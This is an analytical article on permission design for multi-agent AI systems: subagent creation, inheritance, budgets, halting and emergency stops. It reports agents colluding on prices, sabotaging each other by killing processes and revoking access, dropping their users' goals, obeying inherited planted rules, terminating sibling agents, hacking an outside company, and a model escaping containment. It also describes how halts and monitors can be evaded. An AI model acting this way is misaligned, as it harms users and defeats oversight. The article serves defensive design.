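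In a pricing experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, known as Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods have a reason to undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded, using a public board that listed prices to match one another to the penny.

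Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement. Competing sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price, and copies of one model may choose the same number independently. If the agents earned higher profits than in a version where they could not see one another's prices, that would be stronger evidence that they colluded through the board.

The experiment is still a hard case for message permissions. Setting prices is an ordinary part of each agent's job, but each price also gives its rivals information. A rule against messages does not cover prices, and hiding the board would change the market. Designers could have sellers submit sealed prices each round, but agents that later learned the results could respond to them in the next round.

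Indirect channels can also help agents resolve a conflict. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents that sabotaged one another on a shared machine, the agents reached many of their truces by apologising and negotiating in text files and notes attached to code changes. Preventing them from reading what the others wrote there would have removed a way to make peace but left them the access they used for sabotage.

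## Permission to create and direct subordinate agents

Limits on tools and messages are easiest to set when designers know which agents will exist. An agent that can create others changes the team while it works, and each new agent needs its own tools, channels and limits. The permissions table for the team of five covers all this with only a "yes" for the lead.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, define creation as a change to two sets. A is the set of agents, and E is the set of pairs of a parent and its child. An agent a with the "spawn" capability may create an agent b, which updates both sets:

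A ← A ∪ {b} and E ← E ∪ {(a, b)}

The new agent gets a role, a set of capabilities, and all, part or none of its parent's memory. It may exist for one task or indefinitely. Every agent except the main one has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree.

### Directing an agent that already exists

Once the new agent is running, its creator may hold up to four further rights over it, apart from the right to halt it:

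| Right | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assign | Giving the agent a task | Asking the coder to fix the login page |
| Correct | Changing its instructions while it works | Telling the coder to leave the payment module alone |
| Reconfigure | Changing its tools, credentials or standing instructions | Giving the coder a release tool |
| Read the record | Seeing its conversation, tool calls and results | Finding out why the coder deleted a test |

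Reconfiguring is the most powerful of these because it can remove the agent's other limits. In Trinity, a platform for running many agents, permission to call another agent never includes permission to manage it, according to the platform's documentation (*Agent Permissions*). The caller can assign work but cannot change the other agent's schedules or credentials. However, the caller can read the other agent's history and logs, so an agent that only needs to hand over a task can also see the work the other agent did for everyone else.

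Systems also differ in who may correct a subordinate agent and how much weight those corrections have. SAM is an open-source system that runs programming agents in separate workspaces. According to SAM's *Agents Managing Agents*, only an agent's direct parent may message it, stop it or retry its task. SAM inserts the parent's message into the child's conversation as if a person had typed it, so a deceived parent's correction has the same weight as the user's. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a stricter arrangement in Claude Code, where a subordinate acts on its creator's corrections, but no message from another agent can approve a permission prompt or change the subordinate's settings.

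OpenAI's multi-agent interface, which is still in beta, lets a model create subordinate agents within a single request. The model can also message them, give them more work, wait for them, interrupt them and list the whole tree of agents. None of these actions reconfigures an agent. OpenAI documents no rule like SAM's, which restricts such actions to an agent's own subordinates.

### The subset rule

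Talebirad and Nadiri limit what a creator can give away. The creator assigns the new agent a role, properties and connections, and the properties and connections must be "subsets of those available to the creator agent". The new agent also gets a connection to its creator. If P(x) stands for the permissions of agent x, the rule for a creator a and a new agent b is

P(b) ⊆ P(a)

The same holds for any agent that b creates, so no descendant can hold a permission that the agent at the top of the tree lacks. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this property for Amazon's harness of the same name. The rule stops an agent from gaining power by creating a stronger helper. If the researcher in the team of five could create agents, a hostile web page could not get it to create one with a release tool.

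But the rule allows a subordinate to have all of its parent's permissions. In OpenAI's interface, every agent in the tree has all the tools that the developer attached to the request, which satisfies the rule without restricting subordinates any further. Reid and colleagues recommend task-specific permissions at each step of delegation instead of broad inheritance.

The rule also applies only at creation. In OpenClaw, an operator can vary the tools available to an agent according to who sent the message. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that a child keeps the sender's permissions as they stood when it was created, even if the operator later tightens them. OpenClaw still applies its current global and per-agent limits, but a running child can hold a permission that a new one would not get. A stronger rule would require P(b) ⊆ P(a) at every moment, which means withdrawing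 permissions from running agents (covered in the section on runtime enforcement).

Credentials can undermine the rule too, because OpenClaw's fallback to shared logins also covers subordinates, and no setting turns it off.

### Tools or outcomes

Checking the subset rule requires comparing permissions, but comparing lists of tool names can mislead. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared outcomes instead. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and determined which agents and people could cause each one in three programming agents.

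OpenCode has a planning mode in which the main agent cannot use the file-editing tool but can start subordinates that can. If permissions are defined as tool names, this breaks the rule that a subordinate's permissions must be a subset of its creator's. But the planning agent also has a shell, so it can already edit files. A single agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in the normal building mode. A check of tool names would reject a subordinate with the editing tool, although it adds no new power, and accept one with a shell, which can do just as much.

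Chen and colleagues also scored how much authority each participant has. For each outcome, a participant gets 1/d, where d is the size of the smallest group that includes the participant and needs every member to bring the outcome about. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In the mode of Codex that asks the user for approval, the main agent could achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user:

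(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

Its subordinates also scored 0.764. Creating them added more agents with the same authority without requiring any two of them to agree. Gemini CLI has a more limited subordinate for investigating code. In the default mode, it scored 0.115 and the main agent scored 0.527.

### Budgets and rate limits

Some permissions are amounts, and copying an amount multiplies it. Suppose the lead may spend $100 and creates three agents with a limit of $100 each. No child has a higher limit than its parent, so the subset rule holds, but together the four can spend $400. The limit has to cover the sum:

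lead's remaining budget + budgets of all its children ≤ $100

In L3M, a parent agent lends part of its budget to its children. For example, the lead agent could keep $40 and lend each child $20. Eisenach and colleagues prove that no branch of the agent tree can spend more than the agent at its top was given. So far the proof covers one batch of loans, and they say that later loans and repayments need further work.

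Rate limits work the same way. If a service can handle 60 requests a minute from the team, four agents with a limit of 60 each could send 240. Fixed shares prevent this but leave capacity unused when one agent is idle. A shared counter avoids that waste, but one runaway agent can use up the whole team's allowance.

Copying a permission to child agents can also multiply the number of times a tool may be used. A lead agent with permission for a single release could copy it to three children and get three releases. To prevent this, the harness has to transfer the permission to one child or keep one count for the whole tree of agents.

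### Limits on number and depth

If every agent creates k others and the tree has d levels below the root, the number of agents is

N = 1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ

If each agent creates three children, a system with four levels below the first agent has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. OpenClaw's default limits of five active children per agent and five levels would allow 3,906 agents if it had no other limit.

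Systems differ in which quantities they cap. The table lists the defaults from current documentation, including Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. That document covers an experimental feature for longer-lived teams.

| System | Running at once | Levels below the main agent | Total over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multi-agent interface | 3 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
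| Claude Code, subordinates | 20 | 3 | No limit |
| Claude Code, teammates | No hard limit | 1 | No hard limit |
| OpenClaw | 8 overall, 5 per parent | 5 | None documented |

OpenAI's cap on running agents covers the whole tree except the root agent. Developers can raise it, and OpenAI sets no maximum. Such a cap limits how fast a team spends money, but not how much it spends in total. If each subordinate finishes in two minutes and is replaced at once, a cap of three still allows 2,160 agents in a day. A limit on depth would not prevent this, because all of the agents could be direct children of the root. Only a total budget or a cap on the number of agents ever created would prevent it.

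A cap on subordinates also works only if the harness counts them correctly. If it counts a parent's children and then adds another in a separate step, two simultaneous requests can both pass the check and exceed the limit. SAM counts and adds in a single database operation, so the second request fails. It also counts retries towards the limit to prevent endless replacement of failed agents. Claude Code blocks new subordinates when 20 are running. A resumed subordinate counts towards the 20, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit before resuming it, so more than 20 can run at once.

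Deep trees are also harder to direct. In SAM, only a direct parent may control an agent, so the root of a 121-agent tree can correct just 3 of the other 120. Results in OpenClaw also move up one level at a time, and each parent combines them before reporting to its own parent. A finding from the fourth level therefore passes through three other agents before it reaches the main one, and any of them may leave out the important part.

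### Granting a permission without using it

Under the subset rule, the lead in the team of five cannot create a second coder because it has no tools for editing files or running tests. The designers could give the lead those tools, but it reads reports based on web pages, so an instruction planted in a page could then cause it to edit the code directly.

Access-control theory avoids this by separating the right to grant a permission from the right to use it. In the access matrix that Butler Lampson described in 1971, a holder can pass on a permission only if it carries a "copy flag", so a program may be able to use a file but not share it. The file's owner can give others any kind of access to it. The administrative roles in Sandhu and colleagues' model also separate the right to change who holds a permission from the right to use it.

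For agents, let Use(x) be the permissions that x can exercise and Grant(x) those it can give to agents it creates. When a creates b, the harness checks that

Use(b) ⊆ Grant(a) and Grant(b) ⊆ Grant(a)

The original subset rule is the case in which Grant and Use are the same. The lead could have this division:

- Use: edit the task list, message the other four, create agents
- Grant: read the web, edit files, run tests, message the lead

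The lead can now create a second coder without being able to edit files itself, but it cannot create a second deployer, because "release to production" is in neither set. L3M adds the useful condition that an agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself, which Eisenach and colleagues also prove. However, L3M keeps each child within its parent's permissions, so a lead without file access still could not create a coder under L3M.

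This separation is weaker if the lead can also direct the new agent. A lead that cannot edit files itself can create a coder and tell it what to write, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Working through the coder still adds some protection, because the coder has its own sandbox and its own limits on arguments. But if an agent can both grant a permission and assign work to the agent that receives it, designers should treat the first agent as able to use that permission indirectly.

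The list of grantable permissions also doesn't limit which ones the lead may combine. The lead could create an agent that both reads the web and edits files, although the designers had split those tools between two agents. Letting the lead choose from ready-made types, such as "researcher" and "coder", is safer than letting it combine permissions freely.

### Who does the granting in practice

Claude Code uses ready-made types of subordinate agent. Each type has a definition file that lists its tools and can connect the subordinate to an outside server whose tools the parent lacks. This departs from the subset rule, but when a person wrote the file, that person granted the extra permission, not the parent agent. If the user starts the main session from such a file, the file can also list the types of subordinate that the session may create. Claude Code ignores such a list in a subordinate's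 definition, so the list does not restrict a subordinate that can create agents.

The files that define subordinate agents need protection too. Claude Code can write one at the user's request, and it normally starts using a new or edited file within seconds. Permission to edit these files is therefore nearly equivalent to authority to grant permissions. As one safeguard, Claude Code connects to a server defined in a project's own files only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

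A definition can also set how often the subordinate asks for approval. If the main agent asks before every edit, a subordinate can still be set to accept edits automatically, but it cannot skip all prompts unless the main agent does. If the main agent accepts edits automatically, its subordinates do too, whatever their definitions specify. To restrict one of them further, the user has to remove some of its tools.

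Approvals can also pass upwards from a subordinate. When a subordinate working in the background needs permission, Claude Code asks the user in the main session. If the user grants approval for the rest of the session, that approval also applies to the main agent. The subset rule would not cover this because it applies only to what a parent passes down.

In Claude Code's teams, only the lead can create teammates, and it stays the lead for the whole session. Teammates can start ordinary subordinates but not more teammates. Teammates nearly always start in the lead's approval mode. The user can change an individual teammate's mode only after the lead has created it, so a teammate that should be more restricted starts out with too much freedom. A teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically without the lead reviewing it.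 The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts.

In Trinity, only people can give an agent permission to call other agents, except that an agent can always call the agents it created. This prevents an agent from getting around its own limits by creating a helper and using the helper's permissions, but a person has to approve each new working relationship.

### What a child inherits from its parent

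A new agent can receive context as well as permissions. In Claude Code, an ordinary subordinate starts without the parent's conversation and works from a task description written by the parent, while a "fork" receives the whole conversation and the same tools as the parent. An instruction planted in the parent's context would therefore reach a fork automatically, but it would reach an ordinary subordinate only if the parent included it in the task description or the subordinate read it somewhere else.

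In Cai and colleagues' formal model, each agent has a role, and each role has a set of permitted tools. A child agent may access only its role's tools and the memory its parent chose to share. If every agent shares all its memory with its children, an instruction planted in the main agent reaches every descendant. In the tree of 121 agents, that would be 120 copies.

They examined three open-source systems, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, and ran their attacks on OpenClaw. They kept most of its default settings but turned on command-line access.

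In the memory test, the main agent was told to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". It was then told to create a subordinate whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When the subordinate received a message containing the word, it read out the file, although nobody had given it the rule directly.

The test shows that the rule reached the child, but not how. Cai and colleagues conclude that the child received a full copy of its parent's context. However, OpenClaw's documentation describes subordinates as isolated by default, and they note that OpenClaw's model decides whether to keep information in the conversation or save it to a file. The parent may therefore have saved the rule in a file that the child also loaded. The researchers changed the file's contents before sending the word, and the child reported the new version. They took this as evidence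 of a live link to the parent's memory, but any agent that opened the file at that moment would have read the new text.

The tool test used a subordinate whose starting task had nothing to do with running programs. On request, the subordinate ran a harmful program disguised as an audio file and set the program to start at every login. OpenClaw blocked none of these steps. The subset rule may well have held, since the researchers had enabled the command-line access that the subordinate used. The failure was that nobody had limited the subordinate's tools to those its task required.

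In the test of outdated state, the main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the result. Meanwhile, a subordinate changed the word to "COMPROMISED", but the record still described the file as safe. This is the same kind of timing error that SAM had to prevent when counting children, and it can affect any two programs that share a file. Cai and colleagues also argue that a child could keep obeying a planted instruction after its parent had removed it, but this test did not cover that.

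They also got one subordinate to stop another (covered in the next section). They then repeated the attacks with models from five more companies (MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex), and the failures occurred with all five. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the success rates, so it shows that the failures can happen with several models but not how often they happen with each one. The missing checks are still a fault in the software, because changing the model would not add them.

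Hermes and Agent Zero start each subordinate from a prompt written for its role, so less of the parent's context reaches it. Neither system enforces a list of tools for each role. Hermes recognises some critical commands by keywords and asks the user to confirm them. Cai and colleagues attribute the two systems' better protection mainly to their having fewer features.

One proposed fix is a central registry of capabilities. When an agent creates another, the registry records the child's permitted tools, taken from its role, and its rights to create, direct or stop agents. Software checks every later action against this record, which nobody can change. The same work also proposes labelling memory so that a child receives only what its role should see, and keeping a log of withdrawn information that the child must check before acting.

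The paper explains why the relevant fix would have blocked each attack, but it does not report building or testing any of the fixes. The reasoning is convincing for the disguised program, because a registry that gave the subordinate no command-line access would have stopped it from running anything. It is less convincing for the "popcorn" rule, because somebody would have to label that rule correctly when the main agent stored it, and the paper leaves accurate labelling to future work.

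The registry also has drawbacks that the paper does not measure. It applies the subset rule to both tools and capabilities, so a lead without file access could not create a coder. Because its records never change, an agent that needs one more tool halfway through a task would have to hand the task to a new agent, which would lack most of what the first had learned.

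## Permission to halt another agent

Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would record which tools each agent may use and which agents it may stop. But stopping an agent can mean at least four things, which leave the target in very different states.

| Kind of halt | What happens | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Request to stop | The target receives a message asking it to stop | Everything, unless the model complies |
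| Pause | The harness stops calling the model and starts no more tool calls, but keeps the agent's context | The agent's memory and permissions, so it can resume |
| Forced termination | The harness or the operating system ends the agent's program | Files, logins and anything already running on other machines |
| Removal of access | The harness or an outside service withdraws tools or credentials | A running agent that can look for another route |

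In Talebirad and Nadiri's 2023 model, H lists the agents that an agent may halt but does not distinguish between kinds of halt. A halted agent waits for instructions or switches to a default activity, so the halt they describe is closest to a pause.

They do not specify who may give those instructions. Suppose the watcher halts the coder because the lead has passed on a planted instruction. If any message counts as a further instruction, the lead can restart the coder by repeating the assignment. The right to resume an agent therefore needs a list separate from H.

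*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, points out that a program that loses access to one tool may retry, use another tool or route the task through a different channel. Stopping the model prevents this, but tool calls it has already issued may still run. Designers may therefore need to both remove access and stop the model. For example, withdrawing the deployer's release credential prevents new releases, and pausing the deployer prevents it from looking for another way to make one.

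### When the halt is only a message

Talebirad and Nadiri suggest sending the halt signal as a command or message over the system's ordinary channels. In the loop that Bolin describes, a new message reaches the model only when the harness next builds a prompt. A message that arrives during a release therefore cannot affect that release.

After reading the message, the model may continue working because it gives priority to finishing the job or treats the message as a trick. A model that has learned to distrust orders from other agents could reject a genuine halt. Conversely, a web page with the sentence "The watcher has halted this task" might stop the researcher, although the page's author has no permission to halt any agent. If the halt is only a message, H neither guarantees that a permitted halt works nor prevents a forbidden one.

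Researchers have tested whether models obey or carry out stop orders. In one test, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), the order arrives midway through a task.

A more reliable method is to send the halt to the harness, which can check the sender against H and then act without the model's cooperation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how this works, based mainly on the experience of building a desktop harness called Crewroom. The stop request identifies its sender and goes ahead of any waiting messages. The harness checks for a stop before every tool call and every request to the model, because if it checked only once per step, a tool call could run between a stop's arrival and the next check.

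The harness also has to withdraw any open approval requests. Otherwise, a person who clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen could set off an action after the halt. Joshi lists a related failure, in which the stop closes an approval request and the harness reports this to the model as "denied, do not retry". When the agent resumes, it may avoid a step that nobody refused.

### The parent-or-root rule

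Cai and colleagues give a default rule for who may halt whom. κ(a) is the set of capabilities that agent a holds, E is the set of parent-child pairs, and a₀ is the main agent, the root of the tree:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀)

By default, an agent may terminate another only if it has the "kill" capability and is either that agent's direct parent or the root. Explicit authorisation for a particular agent can override this rule.

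The formula does not match its explanation, which lets the direct parent and the root terminate "any of their descendants". Suppose the root creates a planner, the planner creates a coder, and the coder creates a tester. The explanation lets the planner halt both the coder and the tester, but the formula lets it halt only the coder. The formula probably reflects the intended rule, because the root is every other agent's ancestor and would not need a separate clause if all ancestors had the right.

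The broader version is more useful in an emergency. If the coder has given the tester a harmful job, the planner can stop both without waiting for the root. The narrower version limits the damage from a deceived planner. Under either version, no other agent can halt the root, so only people or software outside the tree can do that (covered in the next section).

### One subordinate halts another

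Cai and colleagues showed that OpenClaw did not enforce this rule. They had the main agent create two subordinates, one to report the Bitcoin price every 30 minutes and the other to update it every 10 seconds for an hour. They then told the reporting agent, in ordinary language, to terminate the updating agent. The reporting agent found its sibling and terminated it without their parent's approval.

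The test matters because a deceived subordinate could use the same method against a sibling agent that checks its work. The owner would probably notice that a task had stopped, but perhaps only after the deceived agent had acted.

Cai and colleagues concede that guarding an explicit kill command is not enough, so taking the command away from subordinates would not be a sufficient fix. They explain that the termination came from the agent's reasoning and not from a separate tool call. That explanation is doubtful, since a model only produces text and some software had to end the other agent's work. They do not say how this happened, but they had turned on command-line access for the experiments, so the agent may have used a shell command.

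Their conclusion still holds. An agent with a shell can end a program without a tool named "kill", so the harness has to protect the running agents themselves. It could, for example, run each agent under a separate operating-system account that cannot stop the others' programs.

One proposal is for the harness to suspend any termination that a non-parent starts and ask the shared parent to confirm it. This helps only if the harness recognises the action as a termination and nobody has deceived the parent.

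The proposed registry also has a timing problem. It records that agent b may halt agent c only if b is c's parent, and nobody can change b's record after b is created. A new agent has no children yet, so on a literal reading it could never gain the right to halt any. To avoid this, the registry would have to record a general right to halt one's own children and check at each request whether the requester is the target's parent.

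### The watcher is nobody's parent

The watcher in the team of five creates no agents, so by default it could not halt any. If the lead is the root and created the other four, the default rule reverses the intended arrangement, because a lead with the kill capability could halt the watcher but the watcher could not halt the lead.

Requiring the parent to confirm a halt would not help. If the watcher tried to halt the coder, the harness would need confirmation from the lead, which may have given the coder the bad assignment. The lead has no parent that could confirm a request to halt it.

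The team therefore needs the explicit authorisation that the default rule permits. The designers can withhold the kill capability from the lead and give the watcher a right that covers agents the lead creates later:

H(watcher) = {lead} ∪ {b : b is a descendant of the lead, b ≠ watcher}

The harness has to work out this set at the moment of the halt.

Another solution is to register the watcher as the root of the tree and the lead as its only child. The default rule then lets the watcher halt every other agent and lets none of them halt the watcher, so no exceptions are needed. But the root in Cai and colleagues' model also hands out the work, so the designers would have to give the watcher the capability to kill agents but not the capabilities to create them or assign tasks.

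### Two agents that may halt each other

No agent can halt a deceived watcher in either arrangement. The designers could add a second watcher and let each halt the other, but a deceived watcher could then halt an honest one before the honest one has found the evidence it needs to act.

The two watchers may also halt each other at almost the same moment. If the harness carries out both halts as pauses, both watchers wait for instructions that neither can give. The harness can avoid this deadlock by handling halts one at a time and rejecting any from an agent it has already halted. Which watcher keeps running could then depend on a difference of a few milliseconds.

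When one watcher halts another, it is safer to treat the halt as a sign that one of them is wrong. The harness can pause both, stop the deployer from starting any releases, and ask a person to decide. The parent-or-root rule prevents two agents from halting each other, because they cannot each be above the other in a tree, but it also means no agent can halt the top one.

### A halted parent with running children

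When an agent with children halts, the harness can do one of three things with them:

- **Let them continue.** They keep working, but nobody reads their results or corrects them. In SAM, where only the direct parent may message or stop an agent, the children of a paused parent would have no agent in control of them.
- **Stop them too.** This can waste a lot of good work. In a tree where every agent creates three others and there are four levels below the root, halting one of the root's children would stop 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents.
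- **Hand them to another agent**, such as the halted agent's own parent. Their work continues, but the new parent has to learn what they are doing.

Under Joshi's rule, when an agent is stopped, its helpers also stop and report who stopped them. This is the better default after a prompt injection, because the helpers may be following the injected instruction. If the agent was only stuck in a loop, a new parent agent could take over the helpers and save their work.

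The harness also has to stop the agents in the right order. If it stops the children first, the parent can create another while it is still running. The harness should therefore first block the parent from creating agents, then halt the parent, then its children, and so on down the tree.

### An action stopped halfway

Suppose the deployer is releasing version 4.2 to ten servers, and the watcher halts it after the fourth. Joshi's basic requirement is that no new tool call or model request may start after a stop. The release is already running, so it could continue to all ten servers without breaking this rule. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which no further action of the run may take effect once the caller has seen the stop. That would leave four servers on the new version and six on the old one, which could be worse than running either version on all ten.

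Joshi's own harness failed the stricter standard. In three trials of the mode that runs a single task and exits, a user stopped the harness during a 30-second command. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished making its change. An agent that relies on such a report may repeat the action, so the harness needs to distinguish calls that never ran from calls whose results are unknown. Joshi recommends labelling calls cut off by a crash "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The same label would suit a halted release.

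Khan tested six agent frameworks with small programs that recorded when each action took effect. The programs used no language model, so the results concern the frameworks alone. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported it cancelled.

Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so rejecting it afterwards came too late. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 due in later steps did.

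Resuming can also cause errors. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action in that step before the pause can happen twice. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks avoid this by storing the results of finished work.

Approval requests caused these pauses, not a halt by another agent, but a framework would probably use much the same mechanism for both. How often the gap matters depends on the task. GPT-4o requested a sensitive action alongside others in 14% of runs on tasks written for the study. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. Khan also built a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all these failures and added about a millisecond to each change.

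No such program can decide whether four updated servers are better than ten, so the designers of the release tool have to choose where it can safely stop, such as after each server if the old and new versions work together, or only after restoring the old version everywhere. The watcher's halt can then let the tool run to the next safe point and force it to terminate if that takes too long.

### Three agents with conflicting tasks

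In an Anthropic experiment, three agents each had to convert the same program to a different language. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. Every agent was technically able to halt the others, but no rule determined when it should.

Over four hours, the agents used both forced termination, by killing one another's programs, and removal of access, by disabling accounts and revoking administrative rights. Anthropic sorted the 120 episodes for each model into four outcomes:

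- **Force:** an agent ended the conflict by locking others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a solution, such as standing down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict continued to the end.

Only locking an agent out of its account counts as force here. This makes sense because an agent whose program has died can start it again as long as it still has an account.

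Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each left dozens of episodes unresolved, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but in some of these one agent first won by force, then reversed its action and agreed to a truce. The same happened in some episodes with the earlier Mythos Preview. The truce rate therefore does not measure how often the agents used force. Anthropic notes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action faster.

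Agents can also reach a truce without giving their users what they wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. In many of the successful episodes, the agents instead cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to intervene.

The parent-or-root rule would have forbidden the sabotage, because none of the three agents was another's parent. But it would not have settled the conflict, because each agent was the root of its own tree and none had authority over all three. Somebody with authority over the shared machine would have had to decide which language to use.

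*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied similar cases, in which agents working for different users shared a resource. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. This suggests that such groups need someone to set priorities, but it does not show that the leader also needs the power to halt other agents.

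### Many who can halt, few who can resume

One possible policy is to let many agents halt others but let only a few agents or people resume them. The main argument for it is that a mistaken pause usually costs time, while a missed one can allow permanent damage. More observers are also more likely to notice a problem. If four agents each have a 30% chance of spotting a bad release, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

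1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 76%

Restricting who can resume protects this benefit. If any agent could lift a halt, a single deceived one could undo it within seconds.

But if each of the four has a 5% chance of halting a good release, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is about 19%. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same problems, so four of them would probably catch far fewer than 76% of bad releases.

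Agents may also fail to use their permission to halt others. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses a group of OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. As of August 2026, there was no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the group, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were. Anderson cautions that agents that found the group's hidden message board may already have been inclined to cheat. He also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group.

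The strongest objection to letting one agent halt another is that anyone who deceives an agent can use its halting rights. The attacker could pause the monitoring agent and then act unobserved, or pause the whole team. Allowing only a person to resume agents makes this worse, because all work then waits for that person. If false alarms are frequent, the person may start approving every request to resume without checking.

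These objections are much weaker for a pause than for the other kinds of halt. In the team of five, the designers could let any agent pause the deployer before a release starts, when nothing is half finished, and let only a person resume it. A deceived researcher could then delay a release but could not terminate an agent, revoke a login or interfere with the watcher. A cap on each agent's pause requests would stop any one agent from delaying every release.

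## Who may halt the whole program

Under the parent-or-root rule, no agent can halt the one at the top of the tree, so the power to end the whole program must lie partly outside the tree. A program can end because someone declares the task finished, it reaches a limit on time, steps or money, or someone orders an emergency stop. The lead, any agent, the harness or a person could make each of these decisions. The table gives the typical error of each choice.

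| Who decides | Task finished | Limit reached | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Believes a subordinate's mistaken report of success | Raises its own limit to finish the job | Carries on because it is the agent at fault |
| Any agent | Takes the end of its own part for the end of the task | Counts only its own spending | Stops everything over a false alarm or a planted instruction |
| Harness | Treats a passed check as a finished task | Cuts off work that was nearly done | Misses a danger that no rule describes |
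| A person | Leaves finished work waiting | Notices the overspending too late | Reacts too late |

### Declaring the task finished

In Codex, the model ends the loop when it stops calling tools. This works for one agent talking to a user, who can tell it to continue. In the team of five, a coder that stops calling tools has finished an assignment, but the rest of the team may still be working.

The lead agent knows the whole plan but depends on what the other agents report. The harness can check facts directly, such as whether version 4.2 is running on all ten servers and whether any tool call is still open. But it would also accept code written only to pass a faulty test, like much of the code in Vaid's experiments. A person can judge whether the result is what they wanted, but the team may sit idle overnight until that person checks.

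These errors are a reason to divide the decision to halt. The lead proposes to finish, the harness checks the facts and pauses the team, and a person accepts the result or sends it back. Waiting does little harm beyond the delay, and the team can resume if the person finds a fault.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an open standard for agents that may run on different software or belong to different companies. It has four final states for a task: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. None is specific to reaching a limit, so if an agent runs out of money and reports "failed", the caller cannot tell from the state alone whether to supply a larger budget or look for a bug.

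### Reaching a limit

Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, retells another developer's account of four research agents that ran for eleven days. Two of them messaged each other in a loop, thousands of times a day. Every health check came back normal, and nobody noticed until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. If spending was even, the agents spent about $4,270 a day, so a $500 limit would have ended the loop in under three hours.

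A limit can stop a program even when no one understands what has gone wrong. The harness should control the limit, because an agent in a loop may count its repeated steps as progress, which would give it a reason to extend its own budget. In Hemingway's first experiment, a simulated agent has a cap of 50 steps, and the program returns one result when the agent reaches the cap and another when it is halted from outside. The four A2A states do not guarantee that a reader can tell these two endings apart.

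Most programs need limits on steps, time and money, because none is enough alone. A step limit may not keep a run short, since a single step can start a program that runs for days. A time limit does little to control the spending of 1,000 agents working in parallel, and a money limit does not stop an agent from deleting a database with one cheap command.

Simultaneous requests can break a money limit, just as they can break a cap on subordinates. If 1,000 agents each start a $0.50 call when spending is just below the limit, they can overspend by almost $500. The harness can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of a call before it starts:

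spent + reserved + maximum cost of the next call ≤ limit

The harness should also reserve part of the budget for shutting down. If restoring the old version on half-updated servers could cost $5 in agent work, a program with a $100 limit should start no new work after spending $95. Otherwise it could reach the limit and halt with the servers still half-updated.

### Ordering an emergency stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering of its restricted training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

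In this case, the system raised an alert and a person quickly acknowledged it, but neither action stopped the run. An alert should therefore stay open until the harness confirms that the run has ended. Operators also need to test the automatic shutdown regularly, since a broken one can go unnoticed until an emergency.

If every agent could stop the program, false alarms would be frequent in a large team. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of ordering a mistaken stop, and the mistakes are independent:

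- Chance of at least one mistaken stop in an hour: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%
- Chance of at least one in a day: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

It is safer to let a person, a fixed set of rules or a dedicated watcher trigger a halt of the whole program and have the harness carry it out. The other agents can still report a danger or pause one risky operation.

The agents must not be able to turn the switch back on. In Hemingway's first experiment, the program checks a flag before every step, and the agent is not supposed to be able to change it. The flag in this demonstration is an environment variable, a setting that a program copies when it starts. This is a poor choice for a real switch because code inside the running program can change the copy, but an operator outside it cannot. Hemingway recommends a separate data store or a feature-flag service for real use.

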